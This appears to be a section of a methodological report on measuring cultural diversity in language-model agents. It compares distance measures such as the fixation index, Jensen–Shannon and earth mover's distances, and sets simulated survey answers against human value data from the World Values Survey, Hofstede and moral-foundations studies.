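A low fixation index can hide a large overall difference between two cultures, because small differences add up over many questions. Suppose people in two countries answer 100 unrelated yes/no questions, and on each one 60 per cent of people in the first country and 40 per cent in the second say yes. The index is only 0.04, but counting a respondent's yes answers would be enough to guess their country correctly about 98 per cent of the time. *Machine Learning Culture* trained classifiers to tell members of two cultures apart and used their accuracy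 as the distance between the cultures. The classifiers averaged 95.5 per cent accuracy for the United States against other countries and 97.8 per cent for China. Their accuracy correlated with the fixation index at 0.76 and 0.63 respectively.

Like the Kogut–Singh index, this index behaves like a squared distance, so researchers should take its square root before calculating the diversity ratio for agents. They should also use recent human data. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* updated the distances from the United States with World Values Survey data up to the 2017 wave, and kept the older values only for countries without newer data.

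Some evidence links the index to behaviour. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study by Handley and Mathew of four pastoralist ethnic groups in Kenya, in which larger distances predicted less cooperation between groups. Nobody has shown the same for groups of agents.

### GPT and distance from the United States

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used these distances to study language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people from 65 countries on 262 variables. For each country, they measured similarity as the correlation between GPT's answers and the national averages. This similarity fell as a country's published distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had both figures.

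The researchers took the distances between human populations from the earlier study and did not calculate the fixation index for GPT itself. They compared GPT with people using average answers, so the spread of GPT's 1,000 answers had little effect on the main result. GPT had no national identity, so the comparison tested alignment rather than cultural diversity.

GPT's similarity to a country correlated even more strongly with the country's Human Development Index and the logarithm of its income per person (both 0.85) than with its distance from the United States. That distance may therefore not be the best explanation either. Rich countries also tend to be culturally close to the United States, so wealth and culture are hard to separate in this study. In a principal component analysis, GPT resembled WEIRD countries on the first two components but was an outlier on the third and fourth.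 This fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that most models lie outside the range of human populations.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) come closer to measuring diversity. They compared one multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Alignment was again highest for WEIRD countries. The model's answers varied meaningfully between languages but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. The researchers could not have found this by measuring only how much the answers varied; they had to compare the pattern of distances between the answers with the human pattern.

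### Jensen–Shannon distance

Jensen–Shannon distance compares two distributions without reference to the variance. Let P and Q be the shares of each answer in two populations, and let M be their average. Then

distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

KL(P, M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of p × log(p / m). With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for populations that have no answer in common. In the 51/49 example, the distance is 0.017. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) preferred this distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone, which has no upper limit and changes when P and Q swap places.

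*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used this distance with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset the researchers built from 2,203 questions in Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. They compared the probability that a model developed by Anthropic gave to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Similarity was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions.

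Without a country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards that country's.

Individual questions are more informative than the average. One asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. The model's answers were far more concentrated on one option than those of any of these populations.

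On another question, naming a country created a difference that barely exists among people. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that option 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when answering for a Russian. Two agents with these distributions would be far apart, but the distance would come from a stereotype of Russians.

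### Earth mover's distance

Jensen–Shannon distance has no information about the order of the options. It is the same whether a population moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" or to "strongly disagree". Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, treats the answers as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with K ordered options, it is

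distance = (sum of |F − G|) / (K − 1)

F and G are the shares of the two populations that chose a given option or any option before it, and the sum runs over all options except the last. The result is 1 when one population is entirely at the first option and the other entirely at the last. The two distances give these results on one five-option item:

| Change in the population | Jensen–Shannon | Earth mover's |
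|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from option 1 to option 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Everyone moves from option 1 to option 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers start evenly spread, and 10 per cent of all people move from option 1 to option 2 | 0.14 | 0.025 |
| Answers start evenly spread, and 10 per cent of all people move from option 1 to option 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Earth mover's distance counts a shift of four steps along the answer scale as four times as large as a shift of one step, while Jensen–Shannon distance counts them equally. Earth mover's distance is therefore better for ordered answers, and Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones such as national priorities. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, used Jensen–Shannon distance and the related Hellinger distance as its primary measures. It based a separate score of representativeness on earth mover's distance because the answers were ordered. Greco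 and colleagues also used earth mover's distance to compare their personas with people.

If one population's answers are higher than another's throughout, earth mover's distance equals the difference between the means. The two measures can differ when the distributions have different shapes. Suppose half of one population chooses option 1 and half chooses option 5, while everyone in another population chooses option 3. The means are identical, but the earth mover's distance is 0.5. Muthukrishna and colleagues object that Hofstede's scores also hide differences in spread. Brazil and Turkey have almost identical scores, even though beliefs vary more within Brazil.

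Earth mover's distance takes the order of the options into account, but it counts the step from "rather important" to "very important" in full, even though that step may reflect only a habit of choosing extreme answers. It also treats all steps as equally large. For countries known to differ in response style, a useful check is to combine the options as Muthukrishna and colleagues did and recalculate the distance.

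### What these distances need from agents

An agent that answers each question once does not provide a distribution, so measuring distributions requires many answers for each culture. With one answer per agent, the Jensen–Shannon distance between two agents is 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match, and the earth mover's distance is the difference between their answers as a share of the range. *Aligned but Flattened* used these two formulas for individuals.

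Two agents with the same underlying distribution of answers can appear quite different if each gives only a few answers. If each gives n independent answers to a question with K options, the typical Jensen–Shannon distance between them is about √((K − 1) / (2.8n)). For five options, that is 0.27 with 20 answers each, 0.17 with 50 and 0.04 with 1,000. With 50 answers, the noise would be larger than the distance of 0.14 in the table. Sampling noise also affects earth mover's distance, adding roughly 0.07 for 50 answers spread evenly over five options. Reading the option probabilities directly from the model, as Durmus and colleagues did, avoids this noise.

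It is better to combine the answers of many different personas per country than to repeat one prompt. Repeating a prompt measures how uncertain the backbone is about a single identity, and there is no reason to expect this to match the disagreement among people. For example, a model may put a 95 per cent probability on yes because yes is very likely to be the typical Brazilian answer, even if only 60 per cent of Brazilians give it.

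A third option is to ask the model for the percentages directly, as Daryani and colleagues did. According to earlier work cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models describe the distribution of opinion in a group better than they simulate it.

Matching the distribution of answers to each question is also not enough to reproduce a population. Suppose half of a country is religious, half trusts strangers, and the two are unrelated, so there are four equally large groups of people. Simulated respondents could match both shares even if all the religious ones distrusted strangers and all the others trusted them, which would leave only two groups. Every measure in this section compares one question at a time, so it would show no error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* reports that, in a study by Moon and colleagues, neither personas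 nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. Comparing the correlation matrices of agents' and people's answers is a simple additional test.

### When simulated countries are too uniform

The fixation index depends on how much people in the same country disagree, and this weakness matters more for agents than for people. If one population is split evenly between options 1 and 2 and another between options 3 and 4, they share no answers, but their index is only 0.33. If everyone in the first population chose option 1 and everyone in the second chose option 3, the index would be 1. A simulation can therefore raise its score by removing disagreement within countries.

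Take a question with four ordered options. In country A, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose options 1 to 4, and in country B the shares are reversed. The simulated respondents from A choose option 2 in 95 per cent of cases and option 3 in the rest, while those from B do the opposite:

| Measure | People | Agents | Agents divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation between countries | 0.07 | 0.81 | 12 |
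| Square root of that share | 0.26 | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.39 | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chance that two compatriots disagree | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Chance that any two respondents disagree | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The agents cover two opinions instead of four and disagree less overall, but the share of their variation that lies between countries is 12 times the human share. Combining the options into two categories would reduce the gap, but the agents' share would still be five times as high. Jensen–Shannon distance also overstates the agents' diversity.

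Earth mover's distance does much better here because the agents have nearly the right averages. It can also fail when agents nearly always give their country's majority answer, because this exaggerates small differences between national averages, as in the earlier example about trust. A study should therefore report the chance that two respondents from the same country disagree alongside any distance between countries.

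Real simulations have this problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered comparison with human survey answers, found that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. Their mean normalised variance, which is the variance divided by the largest value possible on the scale, was 0.06. A five-option question would have this variance if 60 per cent of respondents chose one option and 40 per cent chose the next. The simulated and human averages still ranked the 22 questions fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so a test of averages would have missed most of the problem.

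*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) provides direct evidence that a respondent's country explains more of the variation in simulated answers to World Values Survey questions than in human answers. The excess was statistically significant for nearly all 32 combinations of question and country on two Claude models and the larger Llama model. It also appeared in Cramér's V, which measures how strongly answers depend on country on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the answers. The median excess was 0.160 for Claude Sonnet and 0.166 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

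The paper concludes that models caricature groups instead of flattening them. But country can explain a larger share of the variation in answers because differences between countries have grown, because disagreement within them has shrunk, or both. For example, if differences between countries shrink by a quarter and disagreement within them shrinks by three quarters, country explains a larger share even though the countries have become more alike. The evidence for caricature is therefore compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that agents from different countries are too similar.

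*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) takes a more useful approach. It divides the divergence between simulated countries by the divergence between real ones, which is a form of diversity ratio. It marks countries whose divergence is above 150 per cent or below 50 per cent of the human level, so flattened countries are still visible when a few caricatured ones raise the average. It also measures how far each simulated distribution is from the real country's, with measures including Jensen–Shannon and earth mover's distance.

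### Restoring the missing spread

A more ambitious response is to correct the simulated distributions. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, worked with ten countries and 12 backbones. Nine of the countries lie at the outer edge of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The method has four steps:

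1. Draw real World Values Survey respondents from a country and take their answers to the ten items behind the map.
2. Use a language model to turn each answer into a one-sentence description, and combine the sentences into a persona.
3. Give the persona to the backbone and read the probabilities of its answers to 35 other survey questions.
4. Average the probabilities over all the personas from the country.

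These value personas predicted national averages better than country names or demographic personas did for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality changed the results only modestly, less than the wording of the descriptions did. The descriptions worked better when the prompt for writing them warned against inferring wider views, for example that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Without that warning, the backbone apparently added other views that fit the stereotype.

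The personas gave more varied answers than agents with only a country name, but still much less varied ones than people. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature T, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). This spreads the answers but also tends to pull their average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

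Here r is the option's number, and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives five options probabilities of 1, 4, 15, 75 and 5 per cent, for an average of 3.79. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 6, 11, 22, 49 and 13 per cent and lowers the average to 3.51. Including the second factor makes them about 3, 7, 18, 54 and 19 per cent, which returns the average to 3.79 and leaves the variance at about twice the original.

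The researchers chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions. The adjusted distributions came much closer to the human ones, while the error in national averages stayed the same by design. The adjustment also preserves the distances between those averages, so it cannot fix a simulation whose national averages are too similar. It mainly restores disagreement within countries, which would correct an inflated fixation index.

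This method is promising for simulating surveys. It is less suitable for testing how much cultural diversity a backbone can produce from a country's name, because the personas contain real people's values and the spread of answers comes partly from fitting to human data. A test on the Inglehart–Welzel map would be circular, since the personas already contain the answers to its ten questions. The adjustment also changes the probabilities of survey answers after the model has produced them, so it won't affect how the same agents debate or vote unless the researcher finds a way to apply it to those decisions too.

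## The same agents and countries measured in two spaces

Studies that use the Inglehart–Welzel map and studies that use Hofstede's dimensions usually differ in their backbone models, countries and prompts as well as their value spaces. To isolate the space's effect on a diversity score, a researcher has to place the same agents or countries in two spaces and compare the distances.

### When the choice of axes makes no difference

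Two spaces can have different axes and still have the same distances between countries. Suppose one country is at (0, 0) and another at (3, 4), so they are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. If a researcher rotates both axes by 45 degrees, the second country's coordinates become 4.95 and 0.71. Each new axis mixes the two old ones and needs a new name, but the distance is still √(4.95² + 0.71²) = 5.

This works for any angle θ. The new coordinates are

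x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = y cos θ − x sin θ

When we square and add them, the xy terms cancel. Since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, the sum is x² + y² again.

Other operations give different results depending on how the axes were turned beforehand:

| What the researcher calculates | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 5 |
| Distance after dropping the second axis | 3 | 4.95 |
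| Distance after doubling the second axis | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 7 | 5.7 |

Rotating the axes differently for agents and for people would not change a Euclidean diversity ratio, because the distances within each group stay the same. It would distort only the measure of alignment. But component analysis usually drops most of the axes after rotating them. If a researcher runs it on the agents' own answers, it keeps the directions in which the agents differ most, which makes the ratio too high. The components should therefore come from human data.

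Several researchers have asked whether the main models of national culture describe the same space in different ways. Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, combined Hofstede's and Inglehart's ideas into three dimensions: collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust. Kaasa (2021) proposed a combined system in *Merging Hofstede, Schwartz, and Inglehart into a Single System*. Kaasa and Minkov (2022) examined the question directly in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* If two models were exact rotations, choosing between them would change only the names of the axes.

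The published scores cannot all be exact rotations of one another, because a rotation keeps the number of axes, and Hofstede's model has six while the map has two. At best, the map could match two directions in Hofstede's space, and countries that differ only in the other four would share a point on it. The axes would also need the same relative scale, but the map stretches self-expression more than secular values.

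Mahalanobis distance solves the problem of scale. Two value spaces with the same number of axes and the same information give identical Mahalanobis distances, even if one is rotated or stretched relative to the other. But no distance formula can recover an axis that a space leaves out.

Distances between real countries suggest that the value models do not contain the same information. Ng, Lee and Soutar (2007) compared distances based on Hofstede's and Schwartz's dimensions in *Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's Value Frameworks Congruent?* and concluded that the two were not congruent. In *Cultures as Networks of Cultural Traits*, De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020) treat the links between traits, as well as their levels, as part of a culture. Two countries with the same averages can then be far apart, like the real and simulated populations in the earlier example about religion and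 trust, and no rotation of those averages can reveal the difference.

### Nine pairs of countries in two spaces

A small calculation shows how much the choice can matter. It uses Hofstede's published scores for the five countries in Xu and colleagues' main group and for the United States, in the older edition that Zhong and colleagues also used:

| Country | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
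|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 69 | 38 | 49 | 76 | 44 | 59 |
| China | 80 | 20 | 66 | 30 | 87 | 24 |
| Mexico | 81 | 30 | 69 | 82 | 24 | 97 |
| Nigeria | 80 | 30 | 60 | 55 | 13 | 84 |
| New Zealand | 22 | 79 | 58 | 49 | 33 | 75 |
| United States | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 | 26 | 68 |

The second space is the World Values Survey, with distances measured by Muthukrishna and colleagues' fixation index. The distances they give from the United States and from China cover nine pairs of these countries. The index behaves like a squared distance, so the table below gives its square root. The Hofstede distances, the square roots and the rankings were calculated for this report, not taken from a study.

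| Pair | Hofstede distance | Rank | Survey distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and New Zealand | 24 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| United States and Brazil | 72 | 2 | 0.27 | 2 |
| United States and Nigeria | 76 | 3 | 0.36 | 4 |
| China and Brazil | 77 | 4 | 0.40 | 7 |
| United States and Mexico | 87 | 5 | 0.28 | 3 |
| China and Nigeria | 99 | 6 | 0.47 | 9 |
| China and Mexico | 110 | 7 | 0.37 | 5 |
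| United States and China | 112 | 8 | 0.39 | 6 |
| China and New Zealand | 113 | 9 | 0.40 | 8 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, but most of the agreement comes from pairs that include the United States. Ranking the other five countries by their distance from the United States gives almost the same order in both spaces, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Ranking Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand by their distance from China gives unrelated orders in the two spaces, with a correlation of exactly zero. Four countries is a very small sample, but Muthukrishna and colleagues found a similar contrast across 59 countries when they used Hofstede's four oldest dimensions.

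The two spaces disagree most clearly about Mexico, which is the closest of the four countries to China in the survey but the second farthest in Hofstede's space. Long-term orientation and indulgence account for 77 per cent of the squared distance between Mexico and China in Hofstede's space. The two spaces still disagree without those two dimensions. On the remaining four dimensions, Nigeria becomes the nearest country to China, at 28 points, although it is the farthest of the four countries in the survey.

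Because of this disagreement, the same mistake can raise measured diversity in one space and lower it in the other. Suppose that a backbone's Chinese and Mexican agents match their countries perfectly, but its Nigerian agents give the same answers as its Mexican ones. The distance between the Chinese and Nigerian agents would then be 11 per cent too large in Hofstede's space and 21 per cent too small in the survey.

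### Converting survey answers to moral foundations

Researchers can also calculate both sets of scores from a single survey. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, converted the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to moral foundations. Three language models judged which of the six foundations each question reflected, if any, and whether a higher answer meant more or less support for it. The researchers kept a question if at least two models chose the same foundation, which left 88 of the 239 questions.

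The models agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators also largely agreed with the models' choices. Howard and colleagues then compared the converted national averages with those from the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the 15 countries that had both:

| Foundation | Survey questions | Correlation of national averages | Rank correlation |
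|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 17 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Loyalty | 15 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Purity | 24 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Proportionality | 10 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Equality | 12 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Care | 10 | −0.52 | −0.48 |

The researchers discarded the last three foundations. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 countries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.95 for purity and from −0.82 to −0.01 for care. Still, the conversion clearly works for some foundations and not for others.

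In Atari and colleagues' 19 countries, the national averages vary almost as much on equality as on authority. So care, equality and proportionality don't all fail because countries differ less on them and leave less of a pattern to reproduce. The questions that the models assigned to equality must measure something other than what the moral questionnaire measures.

This result casts doubt on conversions that nobody has checked in this way. Zhang and colleagues' conversion of survey questions to Schwartz's values also relied on agreement between language models. Models and people can agree on what a question seems to measure and still be wrong about how people in different countries will answer it.

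A high correlation is not enough for measuring diversity, because the correlation would stay the same even if the converted scores doubled every gap between countries. A researcher who converts people's answers therefore has to convert the agents' answers too.

Using only the three validated foundations also shortens the distances. In the 19-country data, these foundations account for 67 per cent of the average squared distance between countries, so a typical distance shrinks to about 82 per cent of its length. Distances would shrink more for agents that differ mainly on care or equality.

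### Two human references that rank models differently

Howard and colleagues used both sources of human data to test six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The images showed the same person in different national, religious or economic settings. The models listed the person's moral, ethical and political values, and GPT-5.4 assigned each value to a foundation. The models judged a stranger instead of answering as agents, but researchers can compare the differences between countries in their answers with human differences in the same way.

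For the national settings, the table gives the average rank correlation between the models' attributions and the human scores on authority, loyalty and purity:

| Model | Against the moral questionnaire | Against the converted survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.07 | −0.03 |
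| InternVL3-8B | −0.10 | 0.38 |

The two human references match closely on these three foundations, but the model rankings are unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.09. Some of this mismatch may come from the choice of countries. The questionnaire data cover 22 countries and the survey covers 66, so the two tests may not include the same ones.

Another explanation is that some of the correlations reflect very small differences. LLaVA and Molmo have the highest correlations with the survey, although they barely respond to the setting in the image. At least 98 per cent of the apparent change in their lists of values between settings also occurs when the setting stays the same. Over many thousands of answers, a tiny shift can still put countries in roughly the right order, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the shift. With only a handful of countries, the order can also match by chance.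 A diversity ratio would show how small the shift is.

The study also uses the converted scores for religions and income groups, although the check against the questionnaire covered only countries. All six models attributed more authority-related values to people in richer settings, but in the survey, poorer respondents scored higher on the questions assigned to authority, which include confidence in the army and the police. Howard and colleagues treat this as a bias in the models. They may be right, but questions that rank countries correctly may not rank income groups within them correctly, for the same reason that a pattern between countries may not hold between individuals.

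### One set of personas on the map and in moral space

Greco and colleagues placed the same personas on the Inglehart–Welzel map and in the space of moral foundations. They defined ten traits based on the World Values Survey. Religiosity, national pride and happiness have four levels each, trust has two, and the other six traits have three each. This gives 4³ × 2 × 3⁶ = 93,312 combinations. The open model gpt-oss-20B wrote one persona for each combination and then, as that persona, answered the ten questions behind the map and the 36 items of the moral questionnaire.

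On the map, the personas spread much more widely than real countries. In moral space, Greco and colleagues found clear variation on loyalty, authority and purity. They describe care, equality and, to a lesser extent, proportionality as culturally invariant. The design of the study explains much of this contrast, so the contrast doesn't by itself show that the map reveals diversity that the moral questionnaire hides.

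The test on the map is nearly circular. The profiles already describe trust, happiness, national pride and the importance of religion, so a wide spread mainly shows that the model answers consistently with the profiles. The same would be true of Abels and colleagues' value personas.

The moral items are further from the traits, some foundations more so than others. National pride is close to loyalty, and religiosity is close to purity, but none of the ten traits describes compassion for suffering or a preference for equal incomes. Greco and colleagues expected these traits to have stronger effects on the foundations about group cohesion. A set of traits that included generosity and views on taxation might have produced the opposite pattern.

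The published averages also show more variation on care and equality than the word "invariant" suggests. Since every combination of traits occurs once, each level of a trait has the same number of personas and the traits are uncorrelated. The variances that the traits produce can therefore be added up. The table does this for the traits that Greco and colleagues found most relevant to each foundation, and sets the result beside the variation between national averages in Atari and colleagues' 19 countries:

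| Foundation | Traits included | Standard deviation due to these traits | Standard deviation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Six, including materialism and tolerance | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Equality | Materialism | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Proportionality | Materialism | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | National pride | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Authority | Five, including religiosity and child-rearing | 0.70 | 0.35 |
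| Purity | Religiosity | At least 0.73 | 0.54 |

Loyalty, authority and purity vary more than care and equality. But even on care and equality, a few traits alone produce more variation than there is between the averages of real countries.

Two features of the scores make this variation less visible. On care, at least half of the personas give the highest possible score at nearly every level of the relevant traits, so stronger concern for others could not raise their scores. On equality, most scores are low. The average rises from 1.81 for materialist personas to 2.76 for postmaterialist ones, but both are below the midpoint of 3. Greco and colleagues coloured the personas on the map by whether a score was below, at or above 3, which hides this difference of almost a full point.

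Comparing the personas with national averages still overstates their diversity, because each persona represents one person, not a country. A rough estimate from their published quartiles puts their total standard deviation, including the variation among personas that share the trait in the table, at about 0.84 for loyalty and 0.73 for equality. Among individuals in the 19 countries, the standard deviations are about 0.92 and 1.01. The personas therefore vary about 0.9 times as much as individuals on loyalty and 0.7 times as much on equality, although they looked more diverse when compared with countries.

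### What equally likely traits do to the spread

Greco and colleagues warn that their design describes what is possible rather than what is probable. For example, a quarter of the personas are not at all proud of their nationality, and another quarter are very proud. If 5 per cent were not at all proud, 10 per cent not very proud, 35 per cent somewhat proud and 50 per cent very proud, the standard deviation due to pride would fall from 0.72 to 0.60.

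But equal weights can also make the spread too small. In real populations, religious people are often more traditional about gender and child-rearing too, whereas the design makes these traits independent. Five traits contribute to the personas' authority scores. If each pair of traits had a correlation of 0.3, in the direction that makes their effects add up, the scores' standard deviation would rise from 0.70 to about 1.0. Weighting the personas by how often each combination occurs among real respondents would correct both problems, and the researchers plan to explore this.

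Grouping the personas by country would be a poor substitute, because the model chose each persona's country based on its traits. A country's average would therefore reflect the traits the model associates with that country. The model placed 17.5 per cent of the personas in the United States and 0.23 per cent in China, and made almost 99 per cent of them between 30 and 49 years old.

Greco and colleagues also repeated the work with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone models. The overall cloud of points had a similar shape each time, but personas with the same ten traits were on average 1.4 to 1.8 map units apart on different models. Two models can therefore produce the same total diversity while placing individual personas differently.

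The study also tried its own conversion between the spaces. Gemini 3 Pro scored how strongly each level of each trait should express each foundation, and the researchers averaged these scores over a persona's ten traits. The averages differed substantially from the questionnaire results in both level and pattern. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were even less useful because they gave mostly neutral scores.

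The conversion improved for some foundations when it used only the traits that best predicted the questionnaire answers. For gpt-oss-20B, this left national pride as the only trait for loyalty and religiosity as the only one for purity. These traits also remained for the other two models, sometimes along with others. The two spaces are therefore connected through only a few traits. A group of agents with very different levels of trust and happiness is diverse on the map, but its members may have similar views on loyalty and purity.

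### Two questionnaires given to the same people

Schwartz's and Hofstede's frameworks are harder to compare because most human data for the two come from different samples. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave both questionnaires to the same participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their abstract mentions more than 700 participants, but the table describing their dataset, Re³Culture, lists 924. Participants answered once for themselves and once for most people in their culture.

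The researchers calculated Hofstede scores for each person and then averaged them. Individual scores mean little, as discussed earlier, but their average is valid. The formulas only add and subtract answers, so averaging the scores of 200 people gives the same result as applying the formulas to their average answers.

Before applying the standard formula for power distance, Yao and colleagues reversed the answers to the question about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Unless their version of the questionnaire listed the options in the opposite order, more fear would then lower the power-distance score, which could affect the comparison. Each one-point difference between two groups on this question would shift the gap between their scores by 25 points in the wrong direction.

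On Schwartz's values, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and whole cultures differed by 0.354. This fits the earlier evidence that countries differ little in their priorities. But the real gap between the two figures is larger, because demographic groups are smaller than whole cultures and so have less precise averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of 40 people drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.18 points on average by chance, and two groups of 200 by about 0.08.

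Yao and colleagues then had language models simulate the participants from their demographic profiles. The simulated participants' value profiles varied less between demographic groups than the real participants' did. The evidence for this compression is a plot of Schwartz profiles without a ratio of simulated to human spread, so it does not show how strong the compression is or whether it is the same in both spaces. The two axes of the Schwartz plot based on rank differences cover only 46 per cent of the variation.

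The method may also overstate the compression. The simulations used a temperature of 0.2, which keeps random variation low, while the averages of small human groups contain a lot of it. A fair comparison would first estimate the random variation in both, separately for each questionnaire, because Hofstede's formulas magnify it far more than Schwartz's averages do.

The study provides one direct contrast between spaces. Telling commercial models to represent a culture or a demographic profile brought their Hofstede scores closer to the human ones. The same instructions did not consistently help when the models had to rank the values behind their answers to practical questions. A prompt that seems to work in one space may therefore do little in another.

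In nearly all the cultures, the simulations were closer to participants' beliefs about what most people in their culture valued than to participants' own values. Prompts that ask for a country's typical values, as Xu and colleagues' did, may also produce answers closer to these perceived norms. People's beliefs about their culture's public norms are a better human reference for an agent meant to represent those norms, while their personal answers are better for an agent meant to behave like an actual member of the culture.

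### From questionnaires to concrete situations

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a person's Schwartz profile predicts which values matter to them in a particular situation. Participants answered more than 6,000 practical questions, such as whether neighbours should pressure residents to limit their air conditioning during a heatwave. For each answer, participants selected and ranked the values behind it, and GPT-5.4 assigned these to Schwartz's ten values. The researchers then checked whether pairs of values that differed in importance for that answer were in the same order in the participant's Schwartz profile.

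It did so about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Profiles from people with very different priorities did worse, so the questionnaire contains some, but very little, information about practical decisions.

The situation had a much larger influence. On questions about law and social justice, conformity accounted for 20 per cent of the total importance and self-direction for 15. On questions about personal life choices, self-direction had 36 per cent and conformity 12. Some of this shift comes from the procedure, since participants chose mainly from a list of values prepared for each question, and a list for a question about choosing a career will offer more values related to independence. Using two portraits per value makes the profile noisy, and the assignment by GPT-5.4 adds errors, so 53 per cent probably understates the real connection.

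Even so, the result weakens the case for using questionnaire distances to predict how a group of agents will behave. Two agents may have very different Schwartz profiles yet rank the same values highest when they face the same decision. They may also reach the same decision while ranking different values highest. For example, two participants from Singapore said that neighbours should leave the use of air conditioning to personal choice, but one put educating people with facts first and the other put the freedom to choose one's own life first. A simulation that recorded only their votes would treat them as identical, even though a measure of their values would place them far apart.
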